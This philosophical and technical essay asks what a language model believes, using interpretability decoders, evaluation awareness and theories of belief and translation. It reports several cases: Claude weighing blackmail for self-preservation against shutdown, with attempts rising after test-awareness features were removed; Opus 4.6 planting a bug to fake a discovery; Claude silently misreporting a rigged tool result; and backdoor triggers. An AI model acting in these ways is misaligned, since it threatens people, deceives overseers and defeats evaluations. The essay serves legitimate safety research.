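Averaging removes links that hold in only one text between an activation and a word. Suppose raising one number in the activation by 0.1 raises the final score for "fake" by 0.3 in an article about fake fur but lowers it by 0.3 in a recipe. The rates are 3 and −3, which average to 0. If the rates were 3 and 1, the average would be 2, and the link with "fake" would remain. In effect, the lens provides a probe for every token in the vocabulary, calculated from the model's workings instead of labelled examples.

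In one test, the researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to think of a sport and then name it. Just before Claude answered, "Soccer" appeared prominently in the lens. When they replaced the part of the activation corresponding to "Soccer" with the part corresponding to "Rugby", Claude said "Rugby", so the lens had picked out something that affected Claude's report.

This makes the lens relevant to Kripke's stronger principle that people who aren't reticent believe what they are disposed to assent to. But the lens finds a disposition to say a word, which isn't enough for assent because what one assents to is a sentence.

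The researchers also applied the lens to the blackmail scenario, again using Sonnet 4.5. As the model read about the affair and its planned shutdown, the lens showed words such as "leverage", "threat" and "survival". It also showed "fake" and "fictional" early in the prompt. The researchers then removed the parts of the activations corresponding to these two words and similar ones, including "scenario" and "simulation".

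| | Before removal | After removal |
|---|---|---|
| Responses that openly called the scene a test | 71% | 3% |
| Responses that attempted blackmail | 0 of 180 | 13 of 180 (7%) |

These results help us decide between the two explanations of why Claude might refrain from blackmail. Recognising the test seems to have made some difference, but in the great majority of cases the model still refused without recognising it, typically because it considered blackmail wrong. However, Sonnet 4.5 usually said that it was being tested, so the results may not apply to the Opus 4.6 conversation in which Claude didn't mention a test. Removing everything connected with "scenario" and "simulation" may also have impaired the model's thinking about hypothetical situations in general.

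The lens can show the same word, such as "fake", for different beliefs or for an intention, and we can only tell which by reading the rest of the conversation. In the blackmail scenario, "fake" was probably part of a judgement that the scene was fake. In another case, Claude Opus 4.5 read invented search results about Anthropic and ignored them, while the lens showed "fake" and "injection". There, the model took the search results to be fake. In a third case, Opus 4.6 failed to find a bug in some code and decided to insert one and present it as a discovery. "Fake" appeared as it wrote the word "add", most likely because it was planning to fake the discovery.

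The researchers describe the lens's output as a bag of concepts. If it shows "spider", "legs" and "eight", we still don't know how the model connects them. The lens also breaks up longer words, so "blackmail" appears only as "black". An extended version solves the problem of split words by using activations from passages that lead up to each of about 12,700 common words. It can identify "blackmail", but it still produces a list of words rather than a sentence.

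The two decoders agree fairly well about evaluation awareness. The researchers scored each activation by how strongly the lens showed "fictional" and "simulation" compared with unrelated words. The natural language autoencoder had flagged 198 of about 94,000 points in transcripts of Opus 4.6 as showing unstated awareness. In a sample that included all 198, a flagged point had a higher score than an unflagged one about 85% of the time. Because the tools work very differently, their agreement suggests that they are probably detecting something real in the activations. But they may be detecting that the text seems artificial, as Šekrst and Geld suspected.

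The autoencoder and the lens gave different results for the conversation in which Claude answered in Russian. The autoencoder's descriptions mentioned Russian before the word "vodka", but no word specific to Russian appeared in the lens at that point. Perhaps the verbalizer inferred the language from slight hints in the activation, or perhaps the model did represent it in a form the lens couldn't detect. The second explanation is quite possible, because the lens accounts for less than a tenth of the variation in the model's activations. The "champagne" experiment shows that the model didn't need the word "vodka" to settle on Russian, but not whether it had already done so at that point in the message.

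### Asking an activation questions

An activation oracle is a language model that receives another model's activations together with a question about them. Anthropic trained such oracles on three kinds of task. The oracles answered questions about a model whose instructions they couldn't see, such as a model told to act like a pirate. They answered yes-or-no questions about a text, such as whether its sentiment was positive. They also predicted the text that came before or after a given activation.

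The oracles could then answer new kinds of questions. They did well when Anthropic gave them activations from a model playing Taboo and asked, "What is the secret word?" They matched or beat the best earlier method on three of four tasks that involved uncovering what training had added to a model.

An oracle is useful for filling a particular gap in a thought log, because we can ask it how confident the model is, or whether the model is only supposing something. But the question can influence the answer. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that rewording a question changed their oracles' scores by about 10%. One oracle, asked about a conversation on bypassing electronic locks, confidently made up an explanation about memorable brand names. If we asked an oracle whether a model took the user for a Russian, it could say yes only because the question made this seem plausible. The verbalizer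 in a natural language autoencoder always gets the same general instructions, so if it mentions Russian, that is stronger evidence.

Anthropic describes another problem that also affects natural language autoencoders. Suppose a model has picked up several clues that a user is Irish but has not put them together. An oracle might make that inference itself and wrongly report that the model thinks she is Irish. If she is Irish, checking the answer against the facts about her won't reveal the mistake.

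An interpretationist might still say that the model tacitly believes she is Irish if it would act accordingly, but we would have to study the model's behaviour to find out whether it would. The oracle's answer shows only that someone with the model's information could conclude that she is Irish.

*Faithful Activation Verbalization* (Zhao, He and colleagues, 2026) divides the task into two stages to make such mistakes easier to find. One model reconstructs the original text from an activation, and a separate model answers questions using only this reconstruction. Researchers can read the reconstruction to see what the answer is based on. The second model could still infer on its own that the user is Irish, but if the reconstruction contains a few Irish expressions and never mentions her nationality, researchers can at least see that the answer required an inference.

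### Which parts of an entry each tool can fill in

The table compares the decoders with an ordinary probe. "If asked" means the oracle will answer, but the question may influence its answer.

| | Content | Attitude | Degree | Subject | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe | One property or statement, chosen in advance | No | No, only confidence in a label | No | Yes |
| Natural language autoencoder | Sentences on any subject, with many false details | In words, but unchecked | No | In words, but unchecked | Yes |
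| Jacobian lens | Single words | No | No, only a score for each word | No | Yes |
| Activation oracle | An answer to the question | If asked | If asked | If asked | Yes |

**Time** is the easiest part, because every activation comes from a particular token. Timing can affect how we interpret what a model did. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues describe a test in which Claude had to solve an arithmetic problem with a tool rigged to return 492 instead of 491. Claude reported 491 without mentioning that the tool had given a different answer. The descriptions of its activations referred to deception only at the token where it gave this answer. The researchers therefore think Claude noticed the discrepancy as it wrote and had not planned to deceive anyone.

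A complete record would be difficult to produce, though. The autoencoder writes about 500 tokens for each activation, so describing every token in a transcript longer than about 10,000 tokens is impractical. It also reads only one layer. In another experiment, an autoencoder trained on an earlier layer revealed a model's hidden objective, but autoencoders trained on a later layer did not.

The **subject** is partly settled in the same way, since each activation comes from one instance of a model. But that instance may be representing someone else's opinion, such as the user's or a character's. A description could indicate this with a phrase like "the user thinks", though nobody has shown that such phrases are reliable.

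The same is true of attitude. The verbalizer may write that a model "suspects" something, but it first learned to write from Claude's summaries of texts, and its later training rewarded it only for helping to rebuild the activation. If replacing "suspects" with "imagines" made little difference to the rebuilt activation, that training would not teach it to choose the right word.

Experimenters could test this with the method they used for rewards and penalties. They could change "suspects that this is a test" to "imagines that this is a test", add the resulting difference to the model's activations, and see whether the model stopped acting on the suspicion. If it did, the choice between "suspects" and "imagines" would correspond to a real difference in the model. The experiment with the even numbers changed only the content of the description, so it didn't test this.

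To measure how strongly a model believes something, researchers will probably have to return to studying its behavior. A decoder could suggest a proposition to test, such as that the scene is staged. Researchers could then vary the penalty for being wrong about it, as in the quiz. Offering these choices might make the model more suspicious. But if researchers assume how much weight the model gives to errors, its choices would put limits on its degree of belief, which none of the decoders' scores can do.

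## Translating a belief out of the model and between languages

The decoder in the blackmail test wrote in English, and English-speaking researchers reported the belief in English. An Italian newspaper would report it in Italian, and a bilingual reader would take the reports to agree. This agreement is easy to explain if both reports relate Claude to the same proposition. Sententialists, who hold that the words after "that" refer to a sentence, have a harder time explaining it, because on their view the English and Italian reports refer to different sentences.

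### Church's translation argument

Alonzo Church built an argument against sententialism on this difficulty in 1950. Felappi (2014), in *In Defence of Sententialism*, sets it out roughly as follows:

1. According to sententialists, "Pierre believes that snow is white" comes to the same thing as "Pierre believes 'Snow is white'".
2. In Italian, the ordinary report becomes "Pierre crede che la neve è bianca".
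3. The sententialist's version becomes "Pierre crede 'Snow is white'", because it mentions an English sentence and a translation should mention the same one.
4. If sententialists were right, these two Italian sentences would have the same meaning.
5. They don't, because an Italian who knows no English would learn what Pierre believes from "Pierre crede che la neve è bianca" but not from "Pierre crede 'Snow is white'".

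If the words inside quotation marks are translated into Italian, the result mentions an Italian sentence, which the English original did not. This is a reply to the objection that step 3 fails because someone translating a novel puts even the characters' quoted words into Italian.

Felappi doesn't dispute step 3 but questions what follows from step 5. People understand words of their own language even when someone only quotes them, which is why newspapers put asterisks in quoted swear words. Suppose two English speakers hear "Pierre said: 'La neve è bianca'", and only one of them knows Italian. The sentence refers to the same things for both, but only the one who knows Italian learns what Pierre said. A difference in what listeners learn therefore doesn't prove a difference in what a sentence refers to. A translator of a quotation has to choose between keeping the words it refers to and keeping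 what it conveys to readers.

Nathan Salmon, who defends Church, answers that the argument concerns only what the sentences mean, not what listeners can work out from them. Felappi replies that Church himself appealed to what the sentences convey to an Italian. This is a fair reply to Church, but it requires sententialists to accept that even an excellent Italian translation of a belief report refers to something the original did not.

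Leeds (1979), in *Church's Translation Argument*, accepts a consequence of this kind and denies that the ordinary translation means exactly what the English report means. Like Davidson, he compares belief reports with temperature reports, which makes the consequence seem minor. An American forecast of 50 degrees Fahrenheit becomes 10 degrees Celsius in an Italian newspaper. The translator has to change the number to report the same temperature, and nobody concludes that the American forecast did not use a number. Similarly, a translator may have to change the sentence to report the same belief.

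Church's argument is equally strong for a Frenchman, a dog and a language model, because none of its five steps mentions Pierre's language. Speaks, in *What's wrong with semantic theories which make no use of propositions?*, thinks sententialism fails because "Violet believes that the sky is blue" could be true even if Violet spoke no language and had no special connection with the English sentence. But Leeds points out that a believer does not need to speak any language to stand in the relation he has in mind, and on Ludwig and Ray's account, Violet only needs a belief with the content that the sentence has for the reporter.

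A sententialist could answer the argument by saying that the English and Italian reports both refer to the sentence Pierre himself would use, "La neige est blanche", and so refer to the same thing. That answer won't work for a belief that Claude never put into words. In practice, two translators who disagree about Pierre's belief can go back to his French, but for the blackmail test they could go back only to the activations or to the decoder's English, which is already a translation of a sort.

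### Pierre in London

Kripke's puzzle about belief concerns another Pierre, who grows up in France speaking only French. It uses the disquotation principle, that sincere and reflective assent shows belief, and the principle that a true sentence remains true when translated into another language.

1. Pierre has heard wonderful things about London and sincerely assents to "Londres est jolie". By disquotation in French, "Pierre croit que Londres est jolie" is true.
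2. By translation, "Pierre believes that London is pretty" is true.
3. Pierre moves to a run-down part of London and picks up English from his neighbours, without a dictionary. He never realises that the city they call "London" is the one he calls "Londres", and he doesn't change his mind about Londres.
4. He sincerely assents to "London is not pretty". By disquotation in English, he believes that London is not pretty.

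So Pierre has contradictory beliefs, though he has made no mistake in logic. He could be a brilliant logician and never discover the problem, because all he lacks is the knowledge that "Londres" and "London" name the same city. Kripke's stronger principle makes our own account of Pierre contradictory too. Since Pierre would not assent to "London is pretty", the principle implies that he does *not* believe that London is pretty, but we concluded in step 2 that he does.

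It is hard to deny either that Pierre believes London is pretty or that he believes it is ugly. Before he left France, he believed that London was pretty, and moving there did not change his opinion of the city he calls Londres. He now says that London is ugly for the same reasons his English neighbours do, and we readily say that they believe it. Kripke offered no solution, but he showed that the puzzle can also arise within one language. Peter hears of Paderewski the pianist and later of Paderewski the Polish statesman, and wrongly takes them for two men. He may then assent to "Paderewski had musical talent" while thinking of the pianist and deny it while thinking of the statesman.

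*Computational Thought Experiments for a More Rigorous Philosophy and Science* (2024) suggests counting individual belief states instead of asking what Pierre believes in general. Pierre has one state that he expresses with "Londres" and another that he expresses with "London", and an outside observer can see that both concern the same city. This describes Pierre well and explains everything he does. It doesn't settle whether he believes that London is pretty, but perhaps a good description makes that question less pressing.

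### Models that change their answer with the language

Like Pierre, language models can judge the same claim differently in different languages. In *Fair Fact-Checking*, Ahmad, Seyedin and colleagues (2026) asked eight models with public weights to judge 1,500 claims, each in eight languages. When a model judged a claim correctly in English, it got the same claim wrong in another language 15.7% of the time on average. The worst case was Llama 3B in Arabic. It scored 0.857 in English but only 0.523 in Arabic on the scale that researchers use for probes, where guessing scores 0.5.

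The gap between English and the average of the other languages was much smaller in larger models, falling from 0.116 for Llama 3B to 0.014 for Llama 70B. *When Trivia Is Not Trivial* (2026) also found that larger models were more accurate, although several with over 20 billion weights still varied noticeably between languages. *Truth Knows No Language* (2025) compared 12 models in English, Spanish, Catalan, Galician and Basque and found smaller differences in truthfulness than expected.

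On questions of opinion, some recent models give nearly the same answers across languages. *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice* (2026) asked models how they would vote on political proposals in German, French, Italian and Romansh. GPT-5.4 gave the same answer in all four languages 97.9% of the time and Claude 93.8%, compared with 50% for Mistral. Mistral voted yes on 17% of proposals in German and 82% in Romansh, though it refused to answer 42% of the Romansh questions.

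Models also share much of their internal processing between languages. *When Meanings Meet* (2026) describes a model as first converting text into concepts shared across languages, then working with those concepts, and finally converting the result into the output language. Causal evidence supports this account. When researchers copy the activation for a concept from a prompt in one language into a prompt in another, the model can express that concept in the second language.

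Wang, Adel and colleagues (2025), in *Lost in Multilinguality*, measured how similar a model's activations were when it read the same question in two languages. On their scale, 1 means that the activations point in the same direction and 0 that they are at right angles. In the middle layers of two older models, Llama 2 and BLOOM, the similarity between English and other languages reached about 0.8. Some of this similarity came from the questions being of the same kind, since "the capital of Canada" and "the capital of Spain" also produced similar activations. But from layer 12 to layer 28 of Llama 2, activations were more similar for matching questions than for questions with different answers, so the model seems to have represented the answer in a form shared between languages.

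Models can share representations of grammar across languages, as well as facts. *Linear representations of grammaticality in neural language models* (2026) found that a probe for grammatical sentences in one language often worked in others, though not for every pair of languages or in every model.

These shared representations don't always reach the output. When Wang and colleagues asked Llama 2 in Chinese for the capital of Canada, its middle layers favoured the English word "Ottawa", but it answered "Toronto". Ahmad and colleagues found something similar in Arabic, where Llama 3B's own answers were about as accurate as guessing but a probe on its activations scored 0.871.

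They suspected that the model arranged true and false claims in Arabic much as it did in English, but in a different position and at a different angle, so its later layers could not read them. A simplified version of their example shows how this could happen. Each claim has an activation of two numbers, and the model calls a claim true if the first number is high.

| Claim | English | Arabic | Arabic after subtracting its average, (5, 5) | After a quarter turn clockwise |
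|---|---|---|---|---|
| True | (2, 1) | (4, 7) | (−1, 2) | (2, 1) |
| True | (2, −1) | (6, 7) | (1, 2) | (2, −1) |
| False | (−2, 1) | (4, 3) | (−1, −2) | (−2, 1) |
| False | (−2, −1) | (6, 3) | (1, −2) | (−2, −1) |

In Arabic, the first number can be 4 or 6 for both true and false claims, so the model cannot use it to tell them apart. The second number separates them perfectly, but the model does not use it. Shifting and rotating the Arabic activations puts each claim exactly where it would be in English.

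For real activations, the correction is

*h* ← (*h* − *μ*) *R* + *μ*(English),

where *h* is the activation, *μ* is the average activation in the other language, *R* is a rotation (strictly, it may include a reflection), and *μ*(English) is the English average, which was (0, 0) in the example. Ahmad and colleagues calculated *R* from 750 claims in both languages and tested it on the other 750. Applying such corrections in up to three layers raised Llama 3B's score in Arabic from 0.523 to 0.841 without changing any of its weights. Across the eight models, the corrections closed 75% of the gap with English on average.

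A shift and a rotation cannot add information about whether a particular claim is true, so that information must already have been in the model's activations when it gave the wrong answer in Arabic. The probes scored slightly lower outside English (0.910 compared with 0.935), so part of the gap arose because the models represented some facts less well.

### One belief, two or none

Pierre is one person who would give both answers on the same afternoon, but a model that affirms a claim in an English conversation and denies it in an Arabic one may just be two instances that disagree. The puzzle returns if both questions come up in one conversation, or if we ask about the general belief supposedly held in the model's weights. In those cases, the number of beliefs the model has seems to depend on why its answers differ.

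In many cases, the model probably has one belief and expresses it less reliably in some languages. In *Rethinking Cross-Lingual Gaps via Response Variance*, Piratla, Jain and colleagues (2025) tested five models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, partly on questions from Wikipedia pages that exist in only one language. Gemini 2.5 Flash correctly answered 1992 when they asked it in Hindi what year Kreeda Bharti was established, but it was often wrong when they asked in Hebrew.

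Suppose a model gives the years 1992, 1986 and 2001 scores of 4, 2 and 2 in Hindi, which give probabilities of about 0.79, 0.11 and 0.11. If the scores are only half as large in Hebrew, the probabilities are about 0.58, 0.21 and 0.21. The model gives a wrong answer twice as often in Hebrew, but its most probable answer is still 1992. If it had a different belief in Hebrew, a different year would have the highest score.

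We can distinguish these possibilities by asking each question many times in each language and taking the most common answer. This should make the answers in the two languages match more often if the model's most likely answer is the same in both, and less often if it isn't. Piratla and colleagues took ten answers to each question and found that the answers matched more often. They estimate that the most likely answer was the same in both languages for about 90% of the questions from Wikipedia and 95% of those in a multiple-choice test.

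The multiple-choice result is more convincing than the Wikipedia result, because for the Wikipedia questions the researchers compared averages of the answers. Someone who knew nothing about Kreeda Bharti and guessed evenly between 1960 and 2024 would also be right on average.

The Canadian example also looks like a single belief that the model failed to express. "Toronto" may have been one of the slips that Kripke's principle sets aside. But if Llama 2 also planned a trip to Toronto when asked in Chinese to plan a visit to Canada's capital, we would have to say it used a different belief in Chinese, whatever its middle layers contained.

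Other models may have two beliefs, as Pierre does. *On the Entity-Level Alignment in Crosslingual Consistency* (2025) found that models often answer inconsistently when they fail to connect the names of the same thing in two languages. Adding the English name to a question in another language made the answers more accurate and more consistent. Pierre would likewise change his mind if we told him that Londres is London. Adding the name would help less if a model had a single belief and sometimes made mistakes in expressing it.

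In still other cases, the model may have no belief in one of the languages. *SWORD* (Park, Kang and colleagues, 2026) tested five models in eight languages on 500 facts and four false versions of each. Llama 3.1 8B accepted 88% of the true statements in Korean and 85% in German, but it was much worse at rejecting false statements in Korean. A model that says yes to almost everything will score well on true statements whether or not it believes them, so the high Korean score is poor evidence of belief. In some models, the gap between Western and East Asian languages on false statements was as large as 28 percentage points, although Gemini and the Qwen models did not show this pattern.

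Sometimes a model's answers in two languages differ without contradicting each other. Manev (2026), in *Inference-Time Steering for Cross-Lingual Factual Consistency in LLMs*, gives the example of a person with two nationalities, where a model may prefer one true answer in English and another in Bulgarian. Asking Gemma 3 12B in English to answer from the perspective of someone from the other culture moved its answers towards those it gave in that culture's language in eight of nine comparisons. So the model had both answers available, and the language mostly affected which one it gave. *Cross-linguistic disagreement as a conflict of semantic alignment norms in multilingual AI* (2025) discusses the possibility that the words are not equivalent. If one language uses its word for "know" more strictly than another, a speaker could correctly say in one language that someone knows something and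 deny it in the other.

Consistent answers across two languages do not prove that a model has just one belief. *Cross-Lingual Exploration for Parametric Knowledge* (2026) points out that a perfectly accurate model would also be perfectly consistent. A model could learn the same fact separately in each language, just as two people can learn the capital of Canada from different books. The same unusual mistake in both languages would be better evidence of a single belief.

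The number of beliefs can probably change with training. In *PolyFact*, von Rad, Arts and colleagues (2026) trained models on 60,000 facts in 12 languages. One of their methods, which pooled rewards across languages, seemed to make the models' processing less specific to each language. If a model starts with separate states for "Londres" and "London" and ends up with one state for both, there may be no exact point at which two beliefs become one.

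### Quine's indeterminacy of translation

All of this assumes that we know what the sentences in each language mean. Quine argued in *Word and Object* (1960) that a correct translation does not always exist. His example was the word "Gavagai", which a linguist studying an unknown language would naturally translate as "rabbit". But whenever a rabbit is present, so are its attached parts and a brief stage of its life, and "Gavagai" might mean any of these.

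Pointing doesn't help, because we can't point to a rabbit without pointing to some part of it. The linguist might point to an ear and then a foot, and ask whether this is the same gavagai as that. If the speaker says yes, "gavagai" seems to mean the whole rabbit. But the local word that the linguist translates as "the same as" might mean "belongs to the same animal as", and then the speaker would say yes even if "gavagai" meant a rabbit part. Quine thought that, with enough adjustments of this kind, two translation manuals could fit everything the speakers would ever say and still conflict. He concluded that there would be no fact about which manual was right.

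More evidence couldn't settle which of Quine's rival translations is right, because they all predict the same behavior. When we merely lack evidence about whether a stranger's word means "rabbit" or "hare", we can show her a hare and see whether she uses the word.

Quine's linguist could observe only how people behave, but researchers can record all of a language model's activations. If a model had learned both English and the language the linguist was translating, we could check whether its activation for "gavagai" was more like its activation for "rabbit" or for "part of a rabbit". A clear match with "rabbit" would be a good reason to translate "gavagai" as "rabbit".

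A control experiment by Ahmad and colleagues shows that a badly wrong translation between languages lowers the models' scores. Before calculating their corrections, they scrambled the pairs, matching each claim in one language with an unrelated claim in English. The models then averaged 0.621 outside English, compared with 0.853 with the correct pairs and 0.820 with no correction.

Unlike scrambled manuals, Quine's rival manuals could both pair the same English sentence with the same foreign one and differ only in what the words are taken to refer to. If the activations for "gavagai" and "rabbit" match perfectly, we have learned that the model uses the two words in the same way, but not whether both stand for rabbits or for attached rabbit parts. Quine accepted that the same question arises about our own words, which we normally take at face value.

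To work out what in the world a model's activations represent, we would need a theory of what gives an internal state its content. Chalmers thinks such a theory might one day let us work out a model's attitudes from its computations, but he notes that theories based on how a system uses its states often leave the content indeterminate. We could add a rule that favours simpler contents. For example, if a model counts two rabbits where there are four rabbit ears, it is simpler to describe the model as representing rabbits. Quine could reply that this rule reflects what is convenient for us, not a further fact about the model. Full access to activations therefore reduces the problem but does not remove it.

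Few disagreements about models' beliefs are of Quine's kind. "The user is Russian" and "The reply should be in Russian" would lead a model to do different things, and so would "This is a test" and "This text looks artificial". Better experiments could therefore show which belief in each pair a model holds. Even if no evidence could decide between rabbits and attached rabbit parts, researchers should still try to find out whether Claude thought it was being tested.

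### Descriptions put into French

Anthropic's natural language autoencoders allow a more direct test of whether wording matters. One model describes an activation in words, and a second model rebuilds the activation from that description. The two might be using a private code, such as the choice between synonyms or the order of the passages. To check, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues paraphrased some descriptions, shuffled the passages in others, and translated others into French before passing them to the second model. Each change lowered the reconstruction score only slightly, and the drop did not grow as training went on.

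A private code in the English wording would probably not survive translation into French, so most of the useful information must be something the English description and its French translation share, most likely their meaning. This also fits the comparison with temperature scales, since the French sentence describes nearly the same state as the English one.

But the model that rebuilds the activation began as a copy of part of Claude, which can read French. It may convert French and English into the same concepts, whatever the original activation was like. The result would then show how this model handles the two languages, not whether the original activation is independent of language.

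The test also doesn't show that the descriptions are true. A false description can identify an activation, just as the nickname "Tiny" can identify a tall man. After translation into French, the description is still false and can still identify the activation.

Summarising the descriptions in two or three sentences, which loses information, also lowered the score substantially. So did making them more coherent by removing claims that contradicted each other. The contradictory claims must therefore have helped to rebuild the activations. The model may have been considering several possibilities at once, or the claims may have served as hints about the activation rather than statements of what the model took to be true. Either way, we should not read a description as a list of the model's beliefs.

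The descriptions often quote words from the text the model has been reading, which raises a problem similar to the one in Church's argument. Translating the quoted words into French changes what the description mentions, but keeping them in English leaves part of the description untranslated.

### When no sentence fits

English and French are similar languages that developed among people with similar bodies and interests. If a model's state doesn't quite fit any English sentence, it may not fit any French one either, and translating between the two languages would not reveal the mismatch.

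The philosopher Jacob Beck discusses this problem for animals in *Why We Can't Say What Animals Think* (2013). If animals have thoughts with definite contents, it is puzzling that nobody can say exactly what those contents are. Beck thinks a difference in format between animals' thoughts and human language is a more likely explanation than a lack of evidence or of the right words. A thermometer without numbers shows how format could matter. The height of the mercury represents the temperature, and every small change in height represents a different temperature. We can describe the temperature as "warm" or "about 20 degrees", but no part of the column stands for "warm" or "about".

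If Beck is right, neither learning more about animals nor inventing a few new nouns will by itself give us sentences that match their thoughts. But we might describe the thoughts accurately in some other way. Chalmers suggests that a log of a system's attitudes may need new notation for inexpressible propositions, and accepts that even this might capture them imperfectly. For a mouse's sense of where things are, the notation could be a map. A more general option is to specify the set of possible situations in which the state would be accurate.

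We might use examples to describe what a language model believes. A researcher could report that a model places a conversation between a particular benchmark question and a particular message from a real user, but much closer to the benchmark question. This would be more informative than "The model suspects a test", provided that readers knew both examples and how the model treats them.

A notation for a model's internal states can be exact but unhelpful. Printing every number in an activation would leave nothing out, but we wouldn't be able to tell what the numbers meant. A good notation has to let us work out what a state would lead the model to expect or do.

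Using English anyway can distort the state in two ways. Suppose a model places conversations on a scale of how staged they are, from 0 to 1, and becomes gradually more cautious as the number rises. A decoder that has only the words "real" and "test" might switch from one to the other at 0.5:

| Model's position on the scale | Decoder's word |
|---|---|
| 0.45 | real |
| 0.55 | test |
| 0.95 | test |

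The decoder gives opposite descriptions of the first two conversations, though the model treats them almost identically. It also gives the same description of the last two, though the model treats them quite differently. Adding "possibly a test" would help, but it might suggest that the model was uncertain whether it was in a test, when it was quite certain that the conversation was partly staged. That reading would mistake part of the belief's content for low confidence.

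It is unclear how much content in real models can't be expressed in a sentence. Some of what Anthropic's autoencoders failed to rebuild could be such content, but it could also be noise, or details the descriptions had no room for. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues raise the possibility that some information is "unverbalizable", and mention models with a backdoor, a hidden trigger that changes how the model behaves. Such a model may be unable to describe its trigger, even though other methods can detect it. But the trigger might be an ordinary phrase, so this example need not involve content that English can't express.

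Experimenters could look for distortion by collecting conversations that a decoder describes in the same words. If the model behaves differently in some of them, and differences in its activations predict which ones, the description is incomplete. The experimenters could then ask the decoder for a longer description. If the longer one predicts the model's behaviour as well as the activations do, the first was only too short. If no description does, however long, that would be some evidence that the model has a state we have no sentence for.

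## Beliefs about oneself, here and now

The unstated belief researchers have studied most is one a model might express as "I am being tested now." Whether it is true depends on who holds it and when. If two instances of Claude both believe it, one in a staged scene and the other helping a real user, only the first is right. To interpret the decoder's line from the blackmail test, "This feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me", a reader likewise has to work out who "me" is.

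### Knowing the facts without knowing where one fits in

In *The Problem of the Essential Indexical* (1979), the philosopher John Perry described following a trail of sugar around a supermarket, looking for the shopper with the torn sack to tell him he was making a mess. Eventually he realised that the sack was in his own cart. He had believed all along that the shopper with the torn sack was making a mess, but he stopped only when he came to believe what he would express as "I am making a mess." Believing "John Perry is making a mess" would not have been enough if he had forgotten his own name.

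A language model could be in a similar position. Suppose it reads a document that lists conversation 5,211 as a test. It may believe this and repeat it when asked, without knowing that it is in conversation 5,211. Until it finds out, it has no reason to behave differently.

Perry's discovery gave him a de se belief, a belief about himself as himself. David Lewis argued in *Attitudes De Dicto and De Se* (1979) that the belief people lack in such cases may not be a belief in a proposition. He imagined two gods who know every true proposition about their world. One lives on the tallest mountain and throws down manna, and the other lives on the coldest mountain and throws down thunderbolts. Yet neither knows which of the two he is. Lewis concluded that to believe something is to ascribe a property to oneself, such as living on the tallest mountain.

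Models can be copied, so a model could really be unsure which copy it is. Suppose a company tells its model, in every conversation, that it will later replay the conversation nine times as a test. The original instance and the nine replays all read the same text. Each may know that one of the ten is real and nine are tests, but not which of the ten it is. On a common view, each should divide its confidence evenly among the ten and so have a credence of 0.9 that it is in a test, even though it is certain of all the other relevant facts.

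In *Demonstratives* (1989), David Kaplan distinguished a word's character, which is the rule for using it, from its content, which is what it contributes to what is said on a particular occasion. The character of "I" is the rule that it refers to whoever is using it. If two instances of a model both write "I am being tested", their sentences have the same character but different contents. If a user writes "You are being tested" and the model agrees by writing "I am being tested", the contents are the same but the characters differ.

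Perry thought character helps to explain action. If a bear attacks you while a friend is watching, you may both agree about who is in danger. But you think "I am in danger" and curl up, while your friend thinks "you are in danger" and runs for help.

### Truth for a speaker at a time

"Snow is white" has the same truth condition whoever says it, but "I am tired" does not. Davidson (1967), in *Truth and Meaning*, therefore proposed treating truth as a relation between a sentence, a person and a time. In slightly different notation, his condition is:

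"I am tired" is true as spoken by *x* at *t* if and only if *x* is tired at *t*.

The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that nearly every sentence needs some treatment of this kind, because the tense of its main verb refers to a time. Sentences such as "5 plus 7 is twelve" are exceptions.

When a belief remains unstated, there is no utterance to tell us what *x* and *t* are. Davidson partly allowed for this by writing "(potentially) spoken", so that his condition also covers sentences people could have uttered but didn't. If a person silently thinks "I am tired", we can let *x* be the thinker and *t* the time of the thought. Doing the same for a model gives:

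"I am being tested" is true as potentially spoken by *x* at *t* if and only if *x* is being tested at *t*.

However, it isn't obvious what *x* is. It could be the weights, one running instance, the conversation, or a character the model is playing. It also isn't obvious whether *t* is the moment when the model processes one token or the whole conversation, which may last for weeks.

We could not tell from a complete record of a model's activations whether a belief such as "I am being tested" was true. Suppose a real user talks to a model on Monday, and researchers replay the same text on Friday to test the model. The activations should be practically identical. If they amount to that belief on Friday, they did so on Monday too, when the belief was false. In Kaplan's terms, the activations might determine the belief's character, but its content also depends on circumstances outside the model.

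### The reporter's "I" and the reporter's tense

Indexicals also complicate reports of what others say and believe. If Maria says "Otto said that I am a fool", she means that Otto insulted her. If she says "Otto said: 'I am a fool'", she means that he insulted himself. Sententialists think both reports refer to the same sentence, "I am a fool", so they have to explain why the reports tell us different things. Felappi, in *Otto said that I am a fool*, offers an explanation in three steps:

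1. People can't help understanding a sentence in their own language, even when someone only mentions it. If a philosopher uses a sentence about elephants in pink t-shirts as an example, readers know what colour the t-shirts are.
2. In an indirect report, listeners understand "I" as they would if the reporter were speaking for herself. So Maria's sentence can match what Otto said even if his words were "That woman is a fool."
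3. In a direct quotation, the reporter repeats Otto's words and temporarily speaks in his place, so listeners take "I" to be Otto.

The second step describes English, but other languages work differently. In Amharic, a report that translates word for word as "Otto said that I am a fool" can mean that Otto called himself a fool. Some linguists conclude that the Amharic verb changes whom "I" refers to. Kaplan called expressions with this power "monsters" and claimed that English has none. Felappi replies that if sententialism is true, even the Amharic example contains no monster, because the report only mentions the word "I" and doesn't use it to refer to Otto or to the person reporting.

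A separate model, the verbalizer, wrote the decoder's line about the "constructed scenario". In an English indirect report, "me" would refer to the verbalizer, but we naturally read it as Claude, as we would in a direct quotation or in the Amharic report. A direct quotation repeats words that somebody chose, though, and the verbalizer, not Claude, chose "me". Since "designed to manipulate the assistant" might have described the activation equally well, the pronoun is weak evidence that Claude's belief, if it had one, was de se.

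Ordinary English belief reports don't settle whether believers realize that their beliefs are about themselves. In one sense, Perry believed that he was making a mess before he looked in his own cart, because he believed that the shopper with the torn sack was making a mess, and he was that shopper. "The model believes that it is being tested" is ambiguous in the same way. Writing "it itself is being tested" would remove the ambiguity, but researchers rarely do this.

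In *What Galileo Said*, Biro (2021) argues that Davidson's paratactic analysis fails because of a similar problem with tense. Suppose a friend phones on Monday and says "I am in Paris." On Tuesday we report that he said he was in Paris. Davidson would split this report into two utterances, "He said that" and "He was in Paris." Biro objects that the friend said nothing about the past. Changing the second utterance to "He is in Paris" doesn't help, because that would be about Tuesday.

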